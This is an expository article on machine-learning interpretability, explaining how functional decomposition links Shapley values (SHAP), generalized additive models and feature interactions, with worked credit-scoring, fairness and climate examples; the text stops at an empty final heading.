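# Shapley values, additive models and feature interactions: how functional decomposition connects them

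## Additive models, Shapley values and ways to remove a feature

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it widely known in machine learning by using it as the basis for SHAP, a method for explaining the predictions of models. A model takes in a list of features, such as an applicant's income and the size of the loan they want, and returns a number, such as the risk that they default. SHAP treats the features as the group's members and the prediction as their joint earnings, and gives each feature one number for its share.

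Additive models also make predictions understandable, but they need no explanation afterwards because the model is itself a sum of terms that a person can plot and read. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the literature has tended to present Shapley values and additive models as competing approaches. Both split a prediction into parts, though, and since 2022 several groups have shown how to compute Shapley values from such a sum. The link depends on how we define removing a feature from a model that needs all of its inputs to run, a convention that is easy to overlook.

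### Additive models

Take a lender that scores applicants by their log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. With two features, the score might be

$$f(x) = -1.4 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{loan}).$$

The constant alone corresponds to a default risk of about 20 percent. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be curved. In an invented example, an applicant earns 40,000 dollars and asks to borrow 25,000. At those amounts, the income curve is at 0.3 and the loan curve is at 0.4. Adding both to the constant gives a score of −0.7, a risk of about 33 percent, and the lender can explain that risk by citing the value of each curve.

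Logistic regression, the usual method in banks, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the straight lines with smooth functions whose shapes they estimated from the data. The paper's title gave the class its name, usually shortened to GAM. Modellers often cut each feature into bins, which makes its curve a step function with one value per bin, as in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025). Binned logistic scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). Newer GAMs differ mainly in how they fit the curves. The Explainable Boosting Machine builds each curve from many small decision trees, cycling through the features. Neural additive models use one small network per feature, and *BAM*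 (2026) lists several other variants.

The additive form need not reduce accuracy much. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained three models on loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club, using 87 features. One measure they compared was the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer. It was 0.674 for the Explainable Boosting Machine, 0.669 for the boosted-tree model XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. The ranking means little because the gaps are small and the base models were not heavily tuned, but there is no sign that a readable model predicts less well.

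A sum of single-feature curves cannot represent a loan effect that is larger for low earners than for high earners, because $f_2$ adds 0.4 to the score for a 25,000-dollar loan at every income. To represent that, the lender needs an interaction, a further term $f_{12}(\text{income}, \text{loan})$ that depends on both features at once. The lender can still plot this term as a coloured map with income on one axis and loan size on the other. If the term equals 0.2 for the applicant above, the score rises to −0.5 and the risk to about 38 percent.

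Interaction terms are harder to read than curves. A pair term is a correction to the sum of its two variables' curves, so it doesn't show total risk. In the Lending Club study's plot of the income-loan term, a positive value for high earners with small loans means that the two curves together put these borrowers' risk somewhat too low. Their total risk can still be small. Schwartz and colleagues instead take the plot to mean that high earners with small loans are more likely to default than low earners with large ones, which they call contrary to basic financial reasoning. In the same study, adding up to nine pair terms improved the F1 score, a measure of how well the model picks out defaulters, by at most 0.4 percent. A lender could reasonably leave interactions out on these data, though they may matter more on other data.

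For the general definition, let $d$ be the number of features, let $S$ be any set of them, and write $x_S$ for the values that an input $x$ has on the features in $S$. Bordt and von Luxburg call $f$ an additive model of order $n$ if

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\; |S| \le n} f_S(x_S).$$

Each $f_S$ is a component. The component of the empty set is a constant, a component of one feature is a main effect, and a component of two or more features is an interaction. The lender's first score has order 1, which means it has no interactions, and the version with the pair term has order 2. At order $d$, every function $f$ fits the definition, because the whole of $f$ can go into the last term. Similarly, the components are not unique once interactions are allowed, because part of the income curve can move into the pair term without changing any prediction. We therefore need an extra rule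 that determines the components before we can speak of *the* interaction in a model.

### The Shapley value

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shapley values with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The profit when exactly the employees in $S$ come to work is $v(S)$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The problem is to decide how much of the full profit each employee should get, given $v$ for every possible group.

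Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use a small game with three players:

| Group | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Giving each player the average worth of the groups they belong to has two faults. The shares are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25 when there are only 8 to hand out. A player's share can also rise when only another player becomes more productive. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to any group they join. If player 2 raised the worth of every group that includes player 2 by 3, player 1 would still add exactly 1, but player 1's share would rise from 4.25 to 5.75.

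Shapley's rule looks at what a player adds. Let the players arrive one at a time, record by how much the worth rises at each arrival, and average over all possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
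| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8. Players 2 and 3 earn 7 together, 1 more than the 2 + 4 = 6 they earn separately. Whichever of the two arrives later collects the extra 1. Each arrives later in half of the orders, so each gets half of it on average.

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so one can group them. The result is the usual formula for the Shapley value of player $i$ among $d$ players:

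$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For player 2, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for {1}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {1,3}. The increases are 2, 2, 3 and 3 respectively, so the weighted sum is again 2.5.

Why this average and not another? The standard defence is a list of four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together.

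- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the full group.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in those two.
- Dummy: a player who adds the same amount to every group, as player 1 does above, gets that amount. In particular, a player who never adds anything gets zero.

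The proof by Gevaert and Saeys is short and shows what each axiom is for. It starts with a game whose value is 1 if every player in some set $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $R$ never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts sum to 1. Each member therefore gets $1/|R|$. Every game is a weighted sum of games of this type, so linearity determines the players' values in all other games.

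Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of axioms: efficiency (which they call local accuracy), a condition on missing features, and consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall when its contributions rise or stay the same. They claim that these axioms make symmetry redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, constructs a counterexample, so symmetry is still needed as an axiom, but the formula doesn't change.

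### Three ways to remove a feature

A credit model usually returns an error if the income field is empty. So before anyone can compute a Shapley value for a feature, they have to define $v(S)$, the prediction that remains when only the features in $S$ are known. Other explanation methods face the same problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of features, and how they remove them is one of the three choices that distinguish the methods.

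Three ways to remove a feature matter here. Below, $x$ is the input to explain, $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$, and $X$ is a random draw from the data.

Baseline removal puts fixed reference values $b$ in place of the missing ones:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal averages over the missing features as they occur in the data as a whole, whatever the known features are:

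$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Conditional removal averages only over cases that match the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call the marginal version interventional SHAP and the conditional version observational SHAP.

The lender's score, without its pair term, is enough to show how the ways of removing a feature differ. Suppose the loan curve is −0.4 at 5,000 dollars, 0 at 15,000 and 0.4 at 25,000, and that a third of all applicants ask for each amount. Among people who earn 40,000 dollars, half ask for 5,000 and a quarter for each of the larger sums. The earlier applicant earns 40,000 and asks for 25,000, which gives a full score of −0.7. If only the income is known, a baseline loan of 15,000 gives a score of −1.4 + 0.3 + 0 = −1.1, and a baseline of 5,000 gives −1.5. Marginal removal averages the loan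 curve over all applicants, which gives 0 and a score of −1.1. Conditional removal averages it over people with the same income, which gives −0.1 and a score of −1.2. Adding the loan once the income is known therefore raises the score by 0.4 with the 15,000 baseline, 0.8 with the 5,000 baseline, 0.4 with marginal removal and 0.5 with conditional removal.

Baseline removal is exact and takes little compute, but someone has to choose the baseline. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model with an all-zero baseline, where swapping the 0 and 1 codes for gender changes the value assigned to gender from 0 to −10, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Marginal removal averages over many baselines instead of relying on a single arbitrary one. It fills in the missing features with values from many rows of the data and takes the mean of the model's outputs, but this can feed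 the model combinations that never occur. Conditional removal uses realistic combinations but needs a distribution that is usually unknown. In another example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches may rest on one person. In practice, one has to fit another model to estimate the distribution.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and then, to make it computable, assumed that the features are independent. This assumption turns the conditional average into the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while the popular KernelSHAP algorithm approximates the marginal version.

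This limits the uniqueness theorem. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the theorem applies once a value function is fixed and leaves the choice of that function open. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the multiplicity of versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the axioms still determine one division for any given $v$. But the axioms are about $v$, and a user who hears "a feature that contributes nothing gets zero" will think of $f$. Under conditional removal, a feature that the model never uses may receive a nonzero value because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, therefore base the choice on the purpose of the explanation. For a refused applicant who wants to know what to change,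 they recommend marginal removal, because the bank's model is what needs explaining.

With any of the three, $v$ of all the features together is the prediction $f(x)$, while $v(\emptyset)$ is the baseline or average prediction and generally not zero. Efficiency for a model therefore takes the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset).$$

Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the reference prediction, which is a large part of their appeal. But this means that any effect two features have only in combination must be included in the values of individual features. In a second three-player game, the players add 1, 2.5 and 4.5 to any group, regardless of who else is in it. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, the same as in the game where players 2 and 3 do better together than apart. We therefore can't tell from a model's Shapley values alone whether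 its features interact.

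## How a model is split into main effects and interactions

To tell the two three-player games apart, we have to separate what each player contributes alone from what groups add by acting together. For a model, we write $f$ as a sum of components $f_S$ and read off the terms, but the same model can be written as many such sums.

### One function, many sums

A one-line example from Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, is enough to show it:

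$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2).$$

Both sides are the same function, so they fit any data equally well. But a reader who takes the main effect of $x_1$ from the left side will conclude that the prediction rises with $x_1$, while a reader who takes it from the right side will conclude that it falls. The right side moves $2x_1$ from the main effect into the interaction. Such a move is always possible, because a function of both features may contain any function of one of them.

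Yes/no features have the same problem. Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to the score when an applicant has both a low income ($x_1 = 1$) and a large loan ($x_2 = 1$). We can write this as a pure AND interaction with no main effects. But AND equals $x_1 + x_2 - \text{OR}$, so we can also write it as two main effects that each add 1 and an interaction that subtracts 1 from the score of anyone with at least one of the two traits. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) plots four versions of a function of this kind that have identical outputs but contradictory interpretations.

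They also show that the standard regression model with a product term, $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$, has this freedom. For any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$x_1x_2 = (x_1-\alpha)(x_2-\beta) + \beta x_1 + \alpha x_2 - \alpha\beta.$$

The shifted product can therefore be used as the interaction, as long as the slope of $x_1$ changes to $b + d\beta$, the slope of $x_2$ changes to $c + d\alpha$, and the constant absorbs the rest. With $a = 0$, $b = c = d = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta = -1$, both main effects vanish. The usual form sets $\alpha = \beta = 0$, so its slopes describe each feature's effect only where the other feature is zero. Recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius moves that zero point, which changes the coefficient of the feature that temperature interacts with. Requiring every term to have mean zero doesn't fully determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ either. If the features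 are standardised and have correlation $\rho$, any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta = -\rho$ meet the requirement.

This also applies to trained models. SCAN is a neural network that learns which features to combine in each of its terms. Park and colleagues warn against interpreting those terms as they come out of training, and first convert them into a unique form.

### The inclusion-exclusion formula

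A value function supplies the missing rule. When only the features in $S$ are known, it seems natural to ask that the components that use only known features add up to the prediction that remains:

$$v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} f_L.$$

This determines every component, starting from the smallest set. With no features known, the only component in the sum is the constant, so $f_\emptyset = v(\emptyset)$. With feature $i$ known, $v(\{i\}) = f_\emptyset + f_i$, and therefore

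$$f_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

With two features known, $v(\{i,j\}) = f_\emptyset + f_i + f_j + f_{ij}$. Subtracting the constant and the two main effects leaves

$$f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The last term has a plus sign because $v(\{i\})$ and $v(\{j\})$ each contain the constant, so subtracting both removes it once too often. Larger sets follow the same pattern of subtracting and adding back:

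$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

Mathematicians call this inclusion and exclusion. The numbers $f_S$ are also known as Möbius coefficients in combinatorics and as Harsanyi dividends in game theory.

We can check the formula for sets of any size by adding up $f_S$ over all subsets $S$ of a set $T$. Each $v(L)$ appears once for every $S$ that contains $L$, with a plus sign if $S$ has an even number of members outside $L$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. A non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, so the terms cancel for every $L$ except $T$ itself, and the sum is $v(T)$.

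In the first three-player game, the formula gives players 1, 2 and 3 individual components of 1, 2 and 4. The pair of players 2 and 3 gets $7 - 2 - 4 + 0 = 1$, and the other pairs get 0. All three together get $8 - 3 - 5 - 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 - 0 = 0$. In the second game, the individual components are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and every larger group gets 0. The two games have the same Shapley values, but their components show that players 2 and 3 interact only in the first.

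### Choosing a removal method is choosing a decomposition

For a model, the formula has to produce functions, not just numbers. For example, the main effect of income should depend only on income, so that it can be plotted. Bordt and von Luxburg identify the condition for this. They call a value function subset-compliant if $v$ of all the features is the prediction $f(x)$ and $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. Baseline, marginal and conditional removal all meet this condition. Replacing a missing feature with a slightly perturbed copy of its actual value does not, because the result still depends on that feature.

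They then prove a correspondence that runs both ways. Given a subset-compliant value function, the formula for $f_S$ uses only $v(L)$ with $L$ inside $S$, so $f_S$ is a function of $x_S$. Adding up the components of all sets gives $v$ of all the features, which is $f(x)$. The result is therefore a valid decomposition of the model. Conversely, take any decomposition of $f$ into functions $g_S$, however strange, and define

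$$v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} g_L(x_L).$$

This $v$ is subset-compliant, and putting it into the inclusion-exclusion formula returns the same $g_S$. Subset-compliant value functions and decompositions therefore correspond one-to-one.

This correspondence explains the opening example. The version with $+x_1$ corresponds to baseline removal with both reference values at 0. The version with $-x_1$ corresponds to baseline removal with $x_1$ at 0 and $x_2$ at −2, apart from a constant that moves into the main effect of $x_2$. When $x_2$ is −2, the function equals $-x_1 - 2$, which falls as $x_1$ rises. The two main effects of $x_1$ describe its effect at different values of $x_2$, and they seem to contradict each other only when those values are left out.

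The theorem doesn't guarantee that a value function is sensible. For example, we can put all of $f$ into the component of all $d$ features and set every other component to zero. The matching value function is zero until the last feature is known, so it satisfies both conditions but explains nothing. We still have to choose a value function, but we can now do so by deciding how to remove a feature, and people can at least have an informed opinion about that. The theorem also implies that anyone who runs SHAP has already picked a decomposition, perhaps without knowing it.

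Gevaert and Saeys extend the correspondence to explanation methods that are not based on Shapley values. Their theory covers any method defined by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain (such as its output or loss), how to remove features, and how to weight the results for different sets of removed features when combining them. They prove that every way of removing features defines a decomposition through the same formula, and that every decomposition arises in this way. The decomposition and the chosen behaviour together define a game, and the method's attributions are weighted sums of the worths in that game, in some cases after a constant shift. This holds for occlusion, which replaces features by a reference value and records the change in output, and for LIME on tabular data, which fits a linear model to predictions with some features switched off. It need not hold for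 LIME on images, where the features are image segments and their number varies between images.

A benefit of this view is that we can see what separates one method from another. On a table of data, occlusion compares the full prediction with the prediction without feature $i$. From the equation that defines the components, the difference is

$$v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} f_S,$$

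so occlusion credits the feature with its main effect and the whole of every interaction it takes part in. Adding feature $i$ when nothing else is known gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) = f_i$, the main effect alone. In the first three-player game, player 2 gets $8 - 5 = 3$ by the occlusion rule and 2 by the other. The two rules agree on every component and differ only over who gets the 1 that players 2 and 3 earn together. This bookkeeping is as simple as it looks only for methods that explain the model's output. If the behaviour is a loss, the loss of a sum of components is generally not a sum of losses.

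### Functional ANOVA for independent features

Statisticians had a rule of this kind long before SHAP, called functional ANOVA after the analysis of variance. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the basic theorem to Hoeffding (1948) and Stone (1994). The classical version assumes independent features. Marginal and conditional removal then give the same value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, and applying the inclusion-exclusion formula to it gives the components.

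Hooker (2004) defined the same components step by step, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, recount:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(X) - \sum_{L \subsetneq S} f_L(X_L) \,\Big|\, X_S = x_S\Bigr].$$

One takes away everything that smaller sets of features have already accounted for and averages what is left over the missing features.

These components have two convenient properties. The first is that each of them, apart from the constant, averages to zero over any one of its own features. For the pair component, average

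$$f_{12} = f(x_1,x_2) - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_2] + \mathbb{E}[f]$$

over $x_2$ in a model with two features. The first term becomes $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1]$ and cancels the second, and the third becomes $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and cancels the fourth. This condition is also enough to single out the decomposition. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) names it the sum-to-zero condition and pairs it with the uniqueness theorem: exactly one decomposition of $f$ satisfies it, leaving aside inputs that have probability zero.

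The other property is orthogonality, which means that the product of any two different components averages to zero. To see why, pick a feature that only one of the two components contains, and average over that feature first. That component averages to zero while the other stays fixed, so their product averages to zero. We can average in this order because the features are independent. Because the components are orthogonal, the variance of the prediction is the sum of their variances.

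The AND function shows what the rule does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equal to 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Since AND is the product of the two features, its decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = p_1p_2 + p_2(x_1-p_1) + p_1(x_2-p_2) + (x_1-p_1)(x_2-p_2).$$

If both probabilities are one half, the interaction in AND is +0.25 when the features agree and −0.25 when they differ. OR has the same interaction with the sign reversed. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR are both XOR, the function that tests whether two features differ, with main effects added. They therefore define a pure interaction as the part of the outcome's variance that no smaller set of features can explain. Under that definition, each trait has an average effect of half a point, so the lender can no longer choose between saying that neither trait matters alone and saying that each matters fully alone.

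The main effects depend on the probabilities in the formula, though. The main effect of low income equals $p_2$, the share of applicants with large loans. If that share falls from 50 to 10 percent, the main effect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model is the same. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) makes the general point that the decomposition depends on the distribution used for averaging. Lengerich and colleagues argue for using the true distribution of the data, which has to be estimated from a limited sample. The decomposition is therefore unique only for a given model and population. If a lender moves into a new market, the plotted curves will probably change even if the predictions do not.

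Real features are rarely independent. Some versions of functional ANOVA handle dependent features, but they give up full orthogonality. Another option is to keep the classical formulas and average over each feature separately, as if the features were independent. Herren and colleagues point out that the theory requires independence only in the distribution used for averaging, not in the data. Park and colleagues average this way, drawing each feature from its own observed values. As with marginal removal, some of the resulting combinations may never occur in the data.

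### The marginal identification

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, propose a different rule for dependent features. They call it the marginal identification. For every set of features $S$, it requires

$$\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int f_T(x_T)\, p_S(x_S)\, dx_S = 0,$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$. In words, if we average out the features in $S$, all components that contain any of them must cancel in total. What survives is the sum of the components that contain none of them. This is the equation $v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} f_L$ again, applied to the features that remain, with marginal removal as the value function. Exactly one decomposition satisfies the condition, and the inclusion-exclusion formula produces it. How the training algorithm happened to arrange the terms makes no difference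 to the result.

When the features are independent, the marginal identification gives the same components as classical functional ANOVA. When they are dependent, the components differ, because functional ANOVA requires each component to average to zero, while the marginal identification only requires the averages within groups of components to sum to zero.

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate their rule with the function

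$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Both features are standardised, so they have mean 0 and variance 1. Let their correlation be 0.3, and take the input $(1, -0.7)$. The formula needs four values:

- With nothing known, $v(\emptyset) = \mathbb{E}[X_1] + \mathbb{E}[X_2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = 0 + 0 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.
- With $x_1$ known, $x_2$ averages to 0 whatever $x_1$ is, so $v(\{1\}) = x_1 = 1$.
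- With $x_2$ known, $v(\{2\}) = x_2 = -0.7$ for the same reason.
- With both known, $v(\{1,2\}) = 1 - 0.7 - 1.4 = -1.1$, the prediction.

The constant is therefore 0.6. The main effects are $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for $x_1$ and $-0.7 - 0.6 = -1.3$ for $x_2$. The interaction is $-1.1 - 1 + 0.7 + 0.6 = -0.8$. These four terms sum to the model's output, $0.6 + 0.4 - 1.3 - 0.8 = -1.1$. The main effect of $x_1$ is positive at this input, although its Shapley value is zero.

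For a general correlation $\rho$, the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1 - 2\rho$ and the interaction is $2x_1x_2 + 2\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$, $x_1$ has a main effect of −0.6 even at its average value of 0. This shift comes from the product term. Positively correlated features raise the average of $x_1x_2$, which adds 0.6 to the constant. Fixing $x_1$ and drawing $x_2$ independently of it removes the correlation, so the average falls by 0.6, and this drop becomes part of the main effect. The same drop occurs for $x_2$, so 0.6 is subtracted twice, and the interaction has to add it back once.

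How much of this is a fact about the function? The table below splits the same prediction in three ways.

| Way of removing features | Constant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, from the joint distribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Each feature averaged separately | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Baseline of −1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ | −1 | 2 | 0.7 | −2.8 | −1.1 |

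The middle row is classical functional ANOVA with the correlation ignored. Even the sign of the main effect of $x_2$ changes between rows, because the function falls as $x_2$ rises when $x_1$ is −1. All three rows include an interaction, as any decomposition of this function must, because a sum of single-feature curves cannot produce the product $x_1x_2$.

Gevaert and Saeys suggest testing whether a component is pure by decomposing it a second time. A pure interaction should come back unchanged, with every other component at zero. Classical ANOVA components pass this test. The marginal identification's interaction in the middle row, $2x_1x_2 + 0.6$, may look cleaner, but it fails. A second decomposition splits it into a constant of 1.2, two main effects of −0.6 and the same interaction again. The marginal identification therefore does not give pure interactions in this sense when features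 are correlated. Its advantages lie in what one can do with sums of its components.

### Partial dependence plots and protected features

A partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. To draw it for income, one sets everybody's income to 20,000 dollars, leaves their other features as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes. This average is exactly $v(\{i\})$ under marginal removal. In the marginal identification, therefore,

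$$v(\{i\}) = f_\emptyset + f_i(x_i),$$

and the partial dependence plot is the main effect moved up or down by the constant. In the example, the plot for $x_1$ has the height $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$ at $x_1 = 1$.

A partial dependence plot therefore leaves out interactions. Hiabu and colleagues decompose a model that predicts bike-share rentals from the hour, the weather and the type of day. Whether it is a working day has no visible main effect, so its partial dependence plot would be flat. But this feature interacts strongly with the hour. On working days people rent more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon and at night, and these differences average out over the day. If the feature were dropped because of its flat plot, the model would miss the extra morning rentals on working days.

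The partial dependence plot for two features shows the sum of the constant, both main effects and their interaction. So it shows the average risk at a given income and loan size, unlike the interaction plot in the Lending Club study.

The same equation also applies to large sets. Let $U$ contain the features that should not influence a prediction, such as gender and ethnicity, and let $V$ contain all the others. Adding up only the components inside $V$ gives $v(V)$, so

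$$\sum_{S \subseteq V} f_S(x_S) = v(V) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_V, X_U)\bigr].$$

Dropping every component that contains a protected feature is thus the same as averaging the protected features out of the model, and it doesn't require training a new one. If $x_2$ were protected in the example, the remaining prediction would be $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, which is the average of $f(1, X_2)$. Averaging each protected feature separately can give a different reduced model when there are several, but not when there is only one, because then there is no joint distribution of $U$ to preserve.

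Hiabu and colleagues call this de-biasing, but only under a causal graph in which the protected features $X_U$ may influence the other features $X_V$ and the outcome, the other features influence the outcome, and there are no further arrows. The average over $X_U$ then equals the expected outcome if someone set the other features to $x_V$ by intervention, written $\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid do(X_V = x_V)]$, where $m$ is the true relation between features and outcome. The intervention removes the arrow from $U$ to $V$, so a person's working hours, for example, no longer give information about their sex.

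Their simulation shows why this can work better than leaving the feature out. Men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Salary is 1 unit per weekly hour, plus 20 units for being a man. Men therefore earn about 30 more, of which 10 come through hours and 20 are direct discrimination. These are the median gaps between men and women in the predictions of an XGBoost model:

| Data | Full model | Retrained without sex | Components with sex dropped |
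|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Adult census data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Retraining achieves nothing in the simulation because hours predict sex so well that the new model uses them as a substitute. Dropping the components removes nearly all of the direct effect and keeps the effect of hours. Whether the remaining gap of about 10 is fair depends on whether the difference in hours is legitimate, which the method assumes. The model also has to extrapolate somewhat when it predicts salaries for women with typically male hours, because the simulated data contain few of them.

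The result on the census data is much harder to interpret. Retraining already closes almost half of the gap, and nobody knows the causal graph. The remaining components still add up to an average over sex under any graph, because this is arithmetic. But if the assumed graph is wrong, for instance because an unrecorded factor influences both working hours and income, that average is no longer the effect of an intervention, and we can't infer from a gap of 0.05 how much discrimination is left.

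## How Shapley values divide interactions, and when they recover an additive model

In the first three-player game, players 2 and 3 have individual components of 2 and 4, and the pair has a component of 1. Their Shapley values are 2.5 and 4.5, so each gets half of what they earn only together. The same division holds for interactions of any size: a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, or

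$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S}{|S|}.$$

### Why the shares are equal

Fix the input $x$, so that every component $f_S$ is a number. Let $u_S$ be the game that pays 1 if all members of $S$ are present and 0 otherwise. Since $v(T)$ is the sum of the components of all sets inside $T$, we can write

$$v(T) = f_\emptyset + \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} f_S\, u_S(T).$$

In the game $u_S$, the axioms give each member of $S$ a value of $1/|S|$ and every other player zero, as in the uniqueness proof by Gevaert and Saeys. By linearity, player $i$'s value in $v$ is the sum of $f_S/|S|$ over all sets $S$ that contain $i$. The constant $f_\emptyset$ drops out because it is present before any player joins.

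*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) gives another short proof, which uses the orders of arrival instead of the axioms. The component $f_S$ enters the total when the last member of $S$ arrives, and that member receives all of it. In a random order, each member of $S$ is equally likely to arrive last, so each receives $f_S$ with probability $1/|S|$.

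With three features, the first one gets

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_{13} + \tfrac{1}{3}f_{123}.$$

A pair component contributes half its value to each of two features' Shapley values, and a triple component contributes a third to each of three. Each component therefore counts exactly once in the total, so the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the constant.

Neither proof depends on how we remove features. But the components match those of classical functional ANOVA only if the features are independent in the distribution used for averaging. Herren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of their paper did not distinguish these two claims.

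The formula is much older than SHAP. Harsanyi introduced the dividends in his work on bargaining around 1960, and Bordt and von Luxburg trace the formula itself to a theorem that Grabisch published in 1997. They list three independent rediscoveries, by Keevers in 2020, Herren and Hahn in 2022, and Hiabu and colleagues in 2023. The machine-learning papers linked the formula to the model, for which the dividends are functions that one can plot and reuse for every prediction, rather than numbers for a single game.

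Climate scientists arrived at the same formula while looking for a way to divide a simulated change among causes such as carbon dioxide and ice sheets. Lunt and colleagues proposed three methods in 2021. One averages each cause's effect over all orders in which the causes can change, and another divides each interaction equally among its causes. They showed that these two methods agree for up to four causes and conjectured that they always do. Jansma confirmed this by pointing out that both methods give the Shapley value.

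Jansma also ran a simple climate model with 14 factors under a high-emission scenario and measured degree-years above 2°C of warming by 2100, so a year at 3°C counts as one. All factors together produced 141.30 degree-years, but their individual effects added up to only 108.85. A gas that causes half a degree of warming can't push warming past 2°C alone, but it adds degree-years once carbon dioxide has done so. The Shapley value of carbon dioxide was 126.81. No factor can produce negative degree-years alone, so carbon dioxide alone accounts for at most 108.85. At least 17.9 degree-years of its Shapley value therefore come from its share of interactions, but a reader who sees only the Shapley value would probably attribute them to carbon dioxide acting by itself.

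### What one number cannot show

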